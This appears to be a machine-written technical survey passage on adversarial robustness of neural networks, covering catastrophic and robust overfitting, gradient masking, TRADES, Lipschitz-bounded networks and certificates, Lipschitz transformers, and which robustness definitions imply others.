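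A network can lose most of its robustness during adversarial training with little change in the training loss. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches. Within one such interval, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. Along this line, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but the network lost about three quarters of its robustness. Three-step PGD, a weaker test, also failed to reveal the collapse, as accuracy under it was 86% afterwards. To prevent collapse, Pan resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD drops on held-out images. None of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed with these resets, compared with half of the runs without them.

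Researchers still disagree about the cause of catastrophic overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to react to a planted pattern, called a trigger. In this account, the network has overfitted to the FGSM perturbation, which acts as the trigger.

### Hidden gradients

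The collapsed networks are a case of gradient masking, in which harmful inputs are still nearby but gradients no longer help an attacker find them. For example, suppose an engineer multiplies all the weights of the linear classifier by 100. The decision boundary does not move, and the classifier still misclassifies the image whose pixels an attacker has shifted by 0.1. But the score of the original image is now 100, which puts the probability of the true class within 10⁻⁴³ of 1, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the gradient of the loss to zero. FGSM has no direction to follow and returns the original image. An attacker who instead follows the gradient of the raw score succeeds at once.

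Several published defences appeared to work because of masking. Some processed the image in a way that left no useful gradient, for instance by turning pixel values into discrete codes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues recount that Athalye and colleagues defeated such defences in 2018 by replacing the parts without useful gradients with smooth approximations and attacking through those. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) lists five of these defences on CIFAR-10, with accuracies between 0% and 15% under the improved attacks.

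PGD training has held up far better than these defences. High accuracy under one attack may reflect a weak attack, which a longer search or a different loss can reveal.

### Robust overfitting

Even with a strong search, the robustness that a network acquires around its training images can fail to carry over to new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD and tracked its error on attacked test images. The error fell to a low of 43.2% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the size of the weight updates, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the error on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting, and it occurs even though the search still works.

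The size of the effect varied with the dataset and the norm:

| Dataset | Norm and ε | Lowest error under attack (%) | Final error under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 |

The lowest errors are slightly optimistic because they come from using the test set to choose the best point in training. An engineer would have to choose it using separate validation images.

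Rice and colleagues found that stopping training at the right moment was the most effective remedy. With it, plain PGD training matched the more elaborate methods of the time, which suggests that much of the progress those methods had reported came from when their training stopped. Penalties on large weights and several kinds of data augmentation did no better than well-timed stopping. Only extra unlabelled data was a partial exception, giving better results at some points in training but erratic results overall.

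*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the effect is severe at ε = 8/255 and much weaker at 2/255. The remedies it lists include newer forms of data augmentation and methods favouring weights that can be perturbed with little change in the loss. Label noise is one proposed cause. *Does Order Matter* (2026) adds theoretical results showing that robust learning can need far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even for simple data. In 2018, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had already found a related symptom, with loss gradients much larger on test images than on training images.

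### True label or clean output?

Casadio and colleagues assign adversarial training to standard robustness (SR), which requires the network's output to stay within δ of its output at the clean input x̂. However, they state the same min–max loss as Mądry and colleagues, which compares f(x) with the true label y rather than with f(x̂).

With cross-entropy, the loss in fact corresponds exactly to a different definition. Cross-entropy is −log f_y(x), where f_y(x) is the probability of the true class, so

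max over the ε-ball of ℓ(f(x), y) < −log η  ⇔  f_y(x) > η for every x in the ε-ball

The right-hand side is strong classification robustness (SCR). For η = 0.52, SCR requires the worst loss to be below 0.654, and a network that meets this limit also satisfies classification robustness (CR). On this reading, ordinary adversarial training is meant to achieve both SCR and CR.

The mismatch persists in later work by some of the same researchers. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) gives SR as the property, but describes training as a push towards correct classification and writes the loss with the true label y. Casadio and colleagues had argued against such a loss when they discussed training with constraints, because it also penalises a network that is stable but wrong, and so mixes accuracy with robustness. They recommended using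 the network's current output in place of the true label.

Casadio and colleagues' assignment has some merit when the network outputs probabilities. If the true class has a probability of at least 1 − τ throughout the ball, no class probability can change by more than τ within it, so a very low worst-case loss implies SR. But they measured SR on raw scores, for which this implication fails. The score of the true class could rise from 20 to 90, with all others at zero, while the loss stayed close to zero throughout.

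A method that fits SR better is TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed. They began by splitting the inputs that violate CR into two groups: those that the network misclassifies from the start, and those that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. The TRADES loss has a term for each group. In the notation of *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026), with β for the weight of the second term, it is

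ℓ(f(x̂), y) + β · max over the ε-ball of KL( f(x̂) ‖ f(x) )

where KL is the divergence that also appears in AugMix. The label appears only in the first term. The second depends on how far the output moves from f(x̂), so engineers can compute it on unlabelled images. It also controls SR directly. By Pinsker's inequality, no class probability can change by more than √(KL/2), so a true maximum of 0.02 would ensure SR with δ = 0.1. Here too, PGD finds only a lower bound on that maximum. The search cannot start at x̂ itself, where the divergence is zero and has no slope, so Zhang and colleagues first add a tiny amount of random noise.

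Three imaginary images in a two-class problem show how the losses differ. The table gives the probability of the true class at the centre and its range over the ball. I set β to 6, one of the two values that Zhang and colleagues used in their main experiments. SR here means that no probability changes by more than 0.1.

| Probability at x̂ | Range in the ball | CR | SR | Usual adversarial loss | TRADES loss |
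|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 only | fails | holds | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 to 0.91 | fails | fails | 0.71 | 3.88 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 to 0.99 | holds | fails | 0.51 | 2.76 |

The usual loss is highest for the first image, which the network gets wrong throughout the ball, and lowest for the third, which it always gets right. TRADES gives the first image the lowest loss of the three, because the network's output for that image is the same throughout the ball.

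For the second image, the two attacks move the probability in opposite directions. The usual attack selects the input with a probability of 0.49, and training then raises that probability. The TRADES attack selects the input with 0.91, where the network is right and more confident, because 0.91 is further from the original image's 0.51. Training then brings the outputs for that input and the original image closer together. Casadio and colleagues use similar numbers to argue that such a jump in confidence is a fault that CR does not detect.

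The TRADES loss as a whole still trains for CR, because a network that classifies the centre of the ball correctly and keeps the same prediction around it is correct throughout the ball. β sets the balance between these two goals. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, raising β from 1 to 5 increased accuracy under PGD from 44.7% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 87.0% to 81.7%.

An engineer can also use one comparison to find the attack and another to penalise the network. Pan's attack maximises the loss against the true label, but the training loss includes the squared difference between the raw scores of the clean and attacked images, which is an SR penalty. The loss can also compare the network's output with that of a second network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves that training a network to match a teacher's clean output on attacked images is equivalent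 to adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. The definition of robustness used in adversarial training therefore depends on what the loss compares.

### Letting the response change

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, argue that a network need not respond in the same way to every input in the ball. They studied training images so close to the decision boundary that a perturbation of a tenth of the usual ε could change the predicted label. When they weakened or removed the attacks on these images during training, the network's final robustness hardly changed, but its clean accuracy did. They proposed a target that lets the network's internal response change with the input as long as the predicted label stays the same. This target promotes CR but allows changes that SR would forbid.

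Their formal version concerns the output h of each layer. For an adversarial change Δ and every μ between 0 and 1,

h(x̂ + μΔ) − h(x̂) = μ · [ h(x̂ + Δ) − h(x̂) ]

Under this equation, the response halfway to the adversarial image should have changed half as much as it does at the adversarial image. The equation does not include the label or limit the size of the change, so it implies neither CR nor SR by itself. A layer that does not respond at all would also satisfy it. Wang and colleagues present it as a guiding concept, not as a quantity to optimise.

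Their training method, RAAT, weakens the attacks on images near the boundary and adds a consistency term to the usual loss. For each image it makes two augmented copies, a and b, and finds adversarial versions of them, a′ and b′. The term penalises the difference between

f(λa′ + (1 − λ)b′)  and  λf(a) + (1 − λ)f(b)

where λ is a blending weight. At λ = 1 this becomes a comparison of f(a′) with f(a), as in TRADES. The added term thus pulls towards SR, and it is the label-based part of the loss that pulls towards the stated target, CR.

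On CIFAR-10, with the widely used ResNet-18 network, RAAT reached 83.7% accuracy on clean images and 47.9% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. PGD training reached 82.9% and 46.7%, and TRADES reached 79.7% and 47.6%. RAAT's lead over TRADES under attack is about as large as the variation between runs, so the clearer gain is in clean accuracy. These figures count correct labels, so they are evidence about CR but do not measure how far the outputs moved within the ball.

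## What does Lipschitz training make a network robust to?

Lipschitz training tries to limit how fast a network's output changes as its input changes, whereas data augmentation and adversarial training target the loss near each training image. One method adds a constraint loss, which penalises the network when its output changes too fast between a training input and a nearby sample, but does not guarantee a limit. The other method builds a Lipschitz-bounded network, whose weights guarantee that the output changes no faster than a known rate between any two inputs.

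### A penalty at sampled points

A plain example of the constraint loss comes from Usama and Chang (2018), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks with Lipschitz Continuity*. For each training image x̂ they add Gaussian noise to make a second image x̄, and measure the slope between the two:

k = ‖f(x̄) − f(x̂)‖ / ‖x̄ − x̂‖

The training then adds β · max(0, k − L) to the usual loss, where L is the allowed slope and β is the weight of the penalty. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, a network trained this way classified 63.0% correctly, compared with 38.3% after ordinary training. On clean images, it classified 88.9% correctly, compared with 92.8% after ordinary training.

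The slope towards a random neighbour can be much smaller than the steepest slope. The 784-pixel linear classifier described earlier has a Lipschitz constant of 0.56 under ℓ2, but its slope in a random direction is typically 0.56/28 = 0.02. A penalty on random-neighbour slopes above L = 0.1 would almost never take effect, although the classifier's Lipschitz constant is more than five times that limit.

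Casadio and colleagues used PGD to look for worse samples when they trained for Lipschitz robustness (LR) with L = 10 and ε = 0.1. They then ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove such properties, on 200 test images from each of two datasets, and it proved LR for none of them.

Violations of LR can be hard to find because LR must hold at every distance from x̂, including very short ones. Suppose a score rises by 0.5 within the first 0.01 and then stays level. The slope measured from x̂ is 50 at a distance of 0.01, which breaks the limit of 10, but only 5 at the edge of the ball, 0.1 away. All the violations lie less than 0.05 from x̂, and in 784 dimensions a ball of that radius has only 1/2⁷⁸⁴ of the full ball's volume. Random samples will effectively never land there, and PGD usually ends near the edge.

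Usama and Chang also give a theorem that a Lipschitz network cannot change its label within a certain distance of an input. But the theorem assumes that the network's output is always one of a fixed list of labels, and a Lipschitz function with such outputs has to be constant. It also assumes that the network satisfies the Lipschitz limit, which the penalty only encourages.

### A bound for every pair of inputs

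A Lipschitz-bounded network gets its guarantee from its weights, with no sampling. Suppose that one layer, g, changes its output by at most L₁ per unit of input, and the next layer, h, by at most L₂. Then for any two inputs x and x′,

‖h(g(x)) − h(g(x′))‖ ≤ L₂ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L₂L₁ ‖x − x′‖

The limits multiply, and the same argument covers any number of layers.

For a linear layer Wx + b, the constant b cancels in the subtraction. The limit is the largest value of ‖Wz‖₂/‖z‖₂ over all z, known as the spectral norm ‖W‖₂. It equals the largest of W's singular values, which are the factors by which W stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its limit is 1. A network of K linear layers with ReLUs in between therefore satisfies

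L ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖W_K‖₂

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) derives many of the rules needed for other components. When a network adds the outputs of two branches, the limit for the result is the sum of the branches' limits. For batch normalisation, which rescales each channel, the limit is the largest scaling factor.

Engineers estimate the spectral norm by the power method. They start with a random vector u, multiply it by W and then by Wᵀ, rescale it to length 1, and repeat. Each round multiplies the part of u along each singular direction by the square of the corresponding singular value, so the direction with the largest singular value soon dominates and ‖Wu‖₂ approaches the spectral norm. During training, one round per weight update is enough if it starts from the u of the previous update, because the weights change little between updates. Before relying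 on the bound, the engineer has to run the method to convergence, because the estimate approaches the norm from below and an underestimate would make the guarantee false.

### From the bound to a certificate

With a known L, the margin gives a certificate, a radius within which the prediction cannot change. The rule used earlier, which divides the margin by √2·L under ℓ2, has a short proof. Suppose that a network assigns class y to an input x with margin M, and that someone changes the input by δ. Let a be the resulting change in the score of y, and b the change in the score of some rival class. Both are entries of the vector f(x + δ) − f(x), whose ℓ2 length is at most L‖δ‖₂, so

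a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖₂²

The lead of y over the rival changes by a − b. Since (a − b)² = 2(a² + b²) − (a + b)², it follows that

|a − b| ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²) ≤ √2 · L‖δ‖₂

The lead was at least M to begin with. It therefore stays positive against every rival as long as

‖δ‖₂ < M / (√2 · L)

If a network with L = 1 outputs logits of 2, 1 and 0, the margin is 1 and the certified radius is 1/√2, about 0.71. The smallest output change that can alter the class lowers the top logit by 0.5 and raises the runner-up by 0.5, a change of length 0.71. In a 784-pixel image, this radius allows one pixel to change by 0.71 or every pixel by 0.025. If L were 10, the radius would be 0.071.

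The certificate holds for perturbations in every direction, including those no attack has tried. If the network classifies the input at the centre correctly, the certificate proves classification robustness (CR) for any ε below the radius.

### Three ways to impose the bound

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants bounds the constant of every network of this type, but ordinary training leaves this bound too large to be useful, as in the image network that Szegedy and colleagues measured. Most designs are now meant to keep each layer's constant at or below 1, so that the bound is 1 at any depth. They tend to use orthogonal weight matrices (WᵀW = I), which only rotate or reflect their input, so all their singular values are 1. Brau and colleagues sort the methods by whether they impose the limit in the loss, the layers or the optimiser.

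*Parseval Networks* (2017) put it in the loss. The method penalises each weight matrix by (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖², where ‖·‖² here is the sum of the squared entries. After each ordinary weight update it takes a step that lowers this penalty. With a suitable step size, the step is

W ← W ( I + ½(I − WᵀW) )

and it changes each singular value σ to (3σ − σ³)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Enough repetitions would make W orthogonal, but they would cost too much after every update. In practice engineers take only a few steps, so W ends up close to orthogonal and the limit of 1 is only approximate.

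Parameterisation builds the limit into the layer. Its simplest form is spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image generators:

1. Store an unrestricted matrix θ for the layer.
2. Estimate ‖θ‖₂ with the power method.
3. Use W = θ/‖θ‖₂ as the layer's weights.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, through the division, and update θ.

However large θ grows, W has a spectral norm of 1. The division shrinks all the singular values together, though. Values of 4, 2 and 1 become 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the layer flattens differences that may matter for telling classes apart. The Cayley transform avoids this by making every singular value 1. It forms A = θ − θᵀ and uses

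W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

which is orthogonal for every θ. For example, if A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), W is a quarter turn. For an ordinary matrix layer, an engineer can compute W once after training and store it, so either method adds nothing to the cost of using the network.

The third approach changes how the optimiser moves the weights. An ordinary gradient step adds something to W, and the sum is generally no longer orthogonal. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, multiply W by a small rotation instead. Leaving out the running averages of past gradients that they also use, an update goes as follows:

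1. Compute the ordinary gradient G of the loss with respect to W.
2. Remove the part of G that would stretch W, which leaves R = G − W(WᵀG + GᵀW)/2.
3. Multiply WᵀR by a small negative step size to get a matrix Δ. Its transpose is −Δ.
4. Replace W with W · exp(Δ). The matrix exponential of such a Δ is always a rotation, so W stays orthogonal.

The exponential takes a lot of computation, but for a small Δ the first terms of its series, I + Δ + Δ²/2, approximate it closely. For a rotation of 0.03 radians, this approximation lengthens a vector by about one part in ten million. These errors build up over thousands of updates, so after each pass through the data the method replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

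This optimiser works on square matrices, but image networks mostly use convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across the image. Hu and colleagues proved that, for images that wrap around at their edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its grid has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and flip its sign. They therefore replaced convolutions with layers that rotate the channels, shift some of them by one pixel and rotate them back. They scaled this design to two billion parameters.

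### A small slope needs a large margin

It is easy to make L small. A network that gives every input the same scores has an L of zero, but it cannot distinguish between classes. Dividing every logit by 1,000 divides both L and the margin, M, by 1,000. The certified radius, M/(√2·L), therefore does not change, as Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST*.

A large margin alone doesn't make a network robust either. Brau and colleagues compare two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. In a ResNet-56, an ordinary deep network, the margin is 10.2 at the image but drops to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average slope of roughly 146. A Lipschitz-bounded network certifies a radius of about 0.24 for the same image. With L = 1, this requires a margin of only 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's. These distances understate the difference in robustness, because 0.07 is an upper bound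 on the distance to the ResNet's nearest failure and 0.24 is a lower bound for the bounded network.

Training therefore has to widen the margin relative to L. Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2·L·c to every logit except the true class's before computing the cross-entropy, where c is the radius they want. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the true class first, L = 1 and c = 0.5, the adjusted logits are 2, 1.71 and 0.71, and the loss rises from 0.41 to 0.70. The network can lower the loss only by widening the margin or reducing L.

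This loss is an upper bound on the cross-entropy anywhere within c of the image, because no other class's score can gain more than √2·L·c on the true class's score within that distance. Unlike a low loss in adversarial training, a low value therefore proves that the cross-entropy stays low throughout that region. In the example, the true class keeps a probability of at least 0.49 under any change to the image of length up to 0.5. A loss below 0.654 would prove strong classification robustness (SCR) with η = 0.52.

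The same requirement can take the form of an extra class. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add a class ⊥ for inputs that the network cannot certify, and call the result a GloRo Net. With a single L for the whole network, the score of this class is

f_⊥(x) = (highest rival score) + √2 · L · ε

The network abstains if f_⊥ is above the highest class logit. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and L = 1, f_⊥ is 1.71 at ε = 0.5, so the network answers, but 2.41 at ε = 1, so it abstains. No training image has the label ⊥, so ordinary cross-entropy over the enlarged set of classes pushes f_⊥ down. The gradient also runs through the spectral norms used to compute L, so training both lowers the bound and widens the margin.

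The extra class also makes a global definition of robustness possible. No ordinary classifier with more than one class can be robust at every input, because some inputs lie right next to the boundary. Leino and colleagues call a network globally robust if no two inputs within ε of each other receive different non-⊥ classes. A GloRo Net built for ε/2 has this property. If two such inputs did receive different classes, their midpoint would lie within ε/2 of both, and the underlying network would have to assign it both classes. A network that always abstains is also globally robust, so the property is useful only if the network is also accurate.

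An experiment by Tsuzuku and colleagues supports the case for margin losses. They trained a large network on photographs of house numbers in four ways and attacked it with changes of ℓ2 length 0.5. Its accuracy under attack was 21.0% with weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights), 20.4% with a penalty on spectral norms, 17.9% with the Parseval method and 55.1% with their margin loss. The margin loss reduced clean accuracy from about 98.3% to 96.4%. However, the margin was not the only difference, because their method also limited the batch normalisation layers, which could undo the limits on the weights in the other networks.

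Rescaling a finished network does not change its robustness, but the L chosen before training does affect it, because cross-entropy depends on the size of the logits. A network with a low L can lower its loss only by moving the decision boundary well away from the images. With a high L, it can lower its loss while the boundary stays close, which leaves it freer to fit difficult images. A higher L therefore favours accuracy over robustness. Chiron and colleagues adjust L after each pass through the data until the network's predicted probabilities match how often it is right.

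### How loose is the product bound?

Multiplying the spectral norms can overestimate the network's Lipschitz constant when layers stretch different directions the most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Orthogonal layers avoid this mismatch because they don't stretch any direction.

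Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how loose the Lipschitz bound was in a small network for 28 × 28 images. After ordinary training, the bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. After training with their margin loss, it was only 1.42 times the steepest slope found, and the median certified radius had risen from 0.012 to 1.02. That radius is slightly larger than the median change of 0.97 that an attack on the ordinary network needed.

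The bound in a GloRo Net is similarly close to the true Lipschitz constant. For one trained on CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues computed an upper bound of 15.8 and found slopes as steep as 11.0, so the constant lies between the two. The slopes they found around individual images averaged only 3.7. This suggests that a local constant, which covers only the ball around one image, would give larger certificates for the same network. But a local constant has to be computed for each image, and training can in principle make it unnecessary.

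Leino and colleagues argue that if local constants certify a finite set of images at radius ε, some function with a global constant of 1 certifies them too. Images of different classes in the set must be more than 2ε apart, since otherwise the balls of radius ε around them would share a point with two classes. The function gives every input the class of its nearest image in the set and uses the input's distance to the resulting boundary as the score. This score never changes by more than 1 per unit of distance and is above ε at every image in the set, so a global constant of 1 certifies them all. The argument proves only that such a function exists, and Leino and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find it.

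Another response is to compute a better bound. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, but a semidefinite programme, a type of optimisation over matrices, can bound it more tightly than the product bound does by treating all the layers together. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) presents a version that works during training. The computation in its matrix step grows with the cube of the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons multiplies it by eight. For large networks, the paper splits the problem into one condition per layer. But the best value of each condition is the square of that layer's spectral norm, which seems to lead back to the product bound.

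### The trouble with ReLU

Limiting every layer's spectral norm to 1 can leave a ReLU network flatter than it needs to be. For example, the absolute value |x| never has a slope steeper than 1, so a 1-Lipschitz network ought to be able to compute it. The natural construction is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), whose two layers have weights (1, −1) and (1, 1), each with a spectral norm of √2. Dividing both layers by √2 meets the limit, but the network then computes only |x|/2, because one of the two ReLUs is off wherever x is not zero and blocks its share of the gradient. The certified radius depends on how fast the margin grows with distance from the decision boundary, so halving the slope halves the radius.

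GroupSort, an activation function that Anil, Lucas and Grosse introduced in 2019, solves this by sorting the values within small groups. Sorting only reorders the values, so it preserves the length of the gradient. In the example, the first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2, and sorting puts |x|/√2 first and −|x|/√2 second. A final layer with weights (1/√2, −1/√2) then gives exactly |x|. Leino and colleagues used the version with groups of two, called MinMax, because it performed better than ReLU in their networks.

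According to Brau and colleagues, GroupSort's inventors proved that networks built with it can approximate any Lipschitz function without exceeding its constant. The proof is for the ℓ∞ norm and does not carry over directly to ℓ2, the norm most certificates use. Later work recovered the result for ReLU in residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output. Such a network can, for instance, compute −|x| exactly as x − 2·ReLU(x). Both results cover networks with a single output, and the case of several outputs remains open.

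### Weak guarantees under ℓ∞

The spectral norm measures length in ℓ2, and an ℓ2 certificate becomes much weaker when converted to ℓ∞. If all n pixel values change by the same amount t, the ℓ2 distance is t√n, so an ℓ2 radius of r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and √3,072 is about 55. At 36/255, a common ℓ2 radius in this literature, the guarantee therefore covers changes of only 0.65 of a brightness level when every value changes equally. The usual attack in adversarial training changes each value by up to 8 levels.

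Tsuzuku and colleagues' median radius of 1.02 on 28 × 28 images converts to a change of 0.036 per pixel. They note that Kolter and Wong, using the same network and a slower method designed for ReLU networks, had certified robustness to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel for more than 94% of images.

Multiplying the layers' ℓ∞ limits directly does not solve the problem. Under ℓ∞, the limit of a linear layer is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. For a rotation of the plane by 45 degrees, this sum is √2. Two such rotations make a quarter turn, which has a limit of 1, but their product bound is 2. So orthogonal matrices, which make the bound exact under ℓ2, can make it loose under ℓ∞. Leino and colleagues also found the bound loose under ℓ∞ and focused on ℓ2.

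### Attention and transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, pose a harder problem. Their attention layers replace each item in a sequence, such as a word, with a weighted average of all the items. The weights are a softmax of dot products between items, so both the weights and the values being averaged depend on the input.

The sequence R, t, −R shows the effect. If all the layer's own weights are 1, the output for the middle item changes at a rate of (2R² + 1)/3 with respect to t at t = 0. This rate is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. Since R can be arbitrarily large, ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs. Limiting the size of the inputs makes the constant finite, but it may still be very large.

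Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, changed the architecture so that they could compute a bound and enforce it throughout training. They made four main changes:

- They cap the spectral norm of every weight matrix after each update.
- They divide the dot products by d, the length of the vectors, where ordinary attention divides by √d. With a further factor of 1/3, this gives attention a limit of 1 if its inputs have at most unit size.
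- They replace the residual step x + block(x), which can double the limit at every layer, with a weighted average of x and block(x).
- They remove layer normalisation, which rescales each item by its own spread and can amplify small differences without limit.

Lipschitz training worked well on a small scale. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 reached only 21.2% accuracy on ordinary internet text, against 39.4% for an unrestricted model. Matching the unrestricted model required relaxing the caps on the weights until the bound reached 10²⁶⁴.

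Such a bound gives no usable certificate, but it probably reflects the method of calculation more than the network. Once the individual limits exceed 1, they compound with depth, as in the product bound. Newhouse and colleagues recorded a largest internal value of 160 in this network, compared with 148,480 in the unrestricted model. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The layers of Hu and colleagues' two-billion-parameter model are partly based on the overall design of transformers, but they use pixel shifts instead of attention.

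## Which definitions imply which others?

Engineers often train a network for one definition of robustness and then test it for another. For example, Flinkow and colleagues associate adversarial training with standard robustness (SR), but note that most work on verifying networks concerns classification robustness (CR). Satisfying the training definition guarantees satisfying the test definition only if the first implies the second, meaning that every network that satisfies the first around an input also satisfies the second there.

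Whether one definition implies another can depend on how we measure a change in output. Here the output distance in SR and Lipschitz robustness (LR) is the largest change in any single score, unless the text names another norm.

### Slope limits and change limits

LR implies SR. No input in the ball is more than ε away from x̂, so under LR(ε, L)

‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ εL

which is SR(ε, εL). With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, for instance, no score can change by more than 1.

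The converse fails, and a network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show it:

f(x) = ReLU(1000x) − ReLU(1000x − 1)

This score is 0 for negative x, rises to 1 between x = 0 and x = 0.001, and stays at 1 after that. Around x̂ = 0 it satisfies SR(0.1, 1), because it never changes by more than 1. But it violates LR(0.1, 10), which allows a change of only 0.01 at x = 0.001.

LR(ε, L) is equivalent to SR(r, rL) holding at every radius r up to ε, because for any x in the ball, SR with r equal to the distance between x and x̂ gives the LR inequality at x. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for computer programs. It applies the Lipschitz condition to properties of the data, such as which bytes a file contains, regardless of their order. With a Lipschitz constant of zero, this condition is equivalent to robustness at every radius,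 and in general it is strictly stronger than robustness at one fixed radius.

Casadio and colleagues go further and state that some SR networks do not satisfy LR for any L. They argue that, for any fixed L, the Lipschitz inequality fails when x is close enough to x̂. This is true of some functions, such as √|x| around x̂ = 0. That function changes by 0.001 at a distance of 0.000001, a ratio of 1,000, and the ratio grows without limit as x approaches 0. In a ReLU network, however, the change in output shrinks in proportion to the distance as x approaches x̂. In the two-ReLU example, the ratio is 1,000 at x = 0.001 and at every smaller positive x, so the network satisfies LR with L = 1,000.

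The same holds for ReLU networks in general, because the product of the layers' limits is always finite. Brau and colleagues note that every feed-forward network made of standard layers, apart from attention, has a finite Lipschitz constant, and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) gives a bound for networks with arbitrary branching connections. Attention also has a finite constant within an ε-ball, where the inputs are bounded. The claim therefore holds only in the weaker sense that, for every L, some SR network violates LR with that L. Making the climb in the example steeper than L produces such a network.

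LR(ε, L) implies SR(ε, δ) if εL is at most δ. If εL is larger than δ, neither implies the other, since a straight line of slope L satisfies LR but violates SR, while a short, steep climb of height δ satisfies SR but violates LR. In the experiments of Casadio and colleagues, εL was 1 and δ was 10, so LR was ten times stricter than SR even at the edge of the ball.

Converting LR to SR requires multiplying L by ε. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to steer a drone modelled on a gliding seed, penalising the steepest slope that PGD found. They could not express the input distance in their verification tool, so they checked SR instead of LR. They set the allowed output change to L/ε, but LR implies a bound of εL. For L = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, their check allows a change of 0.1, while LR allows at most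 0.00001. The network passed this check at 92.5% of the training points. As they say, any input that fails the check also violates LR, but a network that passes could still have an average slope of 10 across the ball, ten thousand times L.

### Thresholds and winners

Strong classification robustness (SCR) implies CR if the scores are probabilities that add up to 1 and η is at least 0.5, because the true class then has more than half of the total throughout the ball. Casadio and colleagues recommend an η above 0.5, but exactly 0.5 also works, because SCR requires a score strictly above η. A lower threshold does not guarantee CR. For example, with η = 0.4, probabilities of 0.42 for the true class and 0.45 and 0.13 for two others satisfy SCR, but the network picks the wrong class.

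CR does not imply SCR. Suppose a ten-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.19, and each of the other nine classes 0.09, at every input in the ball. The network satisfies CR, but 0.19 is far below an SCR threshold of η = 0.52. CR guarantees only that the probability of the true class exceeds 1/m, where m is the number of classes. With two classes, CR is therefore identical to SCR with η = 0.5.

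For raw scores, neither SCR nor CR implies the other. If the true class scores 3 and another class scores 5, SCR holds with η = 0.52 but the network is wrong. If the true class scores 0.3 and nine others score −4 each, the network is right but SCR fails, although softmax would give the true class a probability of 0.89. Casadio and colleagues' proof that SCR implies CR assumes a softmax layer, so it does not cover the networks they tested, which had clamped raw scores because their verifier could not handle softmax. Requiring the true class to outscore every other class would avoid the problem. This condition is CR written without argmax, and it means the same for raw scores and probabilities.

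### From 51% to 49%, or to 91%

LR and SR limit how far the output moves, while CR and SCR concern the score of the true class. Casadio and colleagues use two handwritten 7s to show that these requirements differ. The network gives one image an 85% chance of being a 7 and the other, which looks somewhat like a 9, only 51%. A small perturbation then changes these probabilities. The table applies SR with δ = 0.1 to their four cases and to a fifth, in which the probability of a 7 falls from 85% to 60%. It treats 7 and 9 as the only classes.

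| Probability of "7" | Change | CR | SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% to 83% | 0.02 | holds | holds |
| 85% to 45% | 0.40 | fails | fails |
| 51% to 49% | 0.02 | fails | holds |
| 51% to 91% | 0.40 | holds | fails |
| 85% to 60% | 0.25 | holds | fails |
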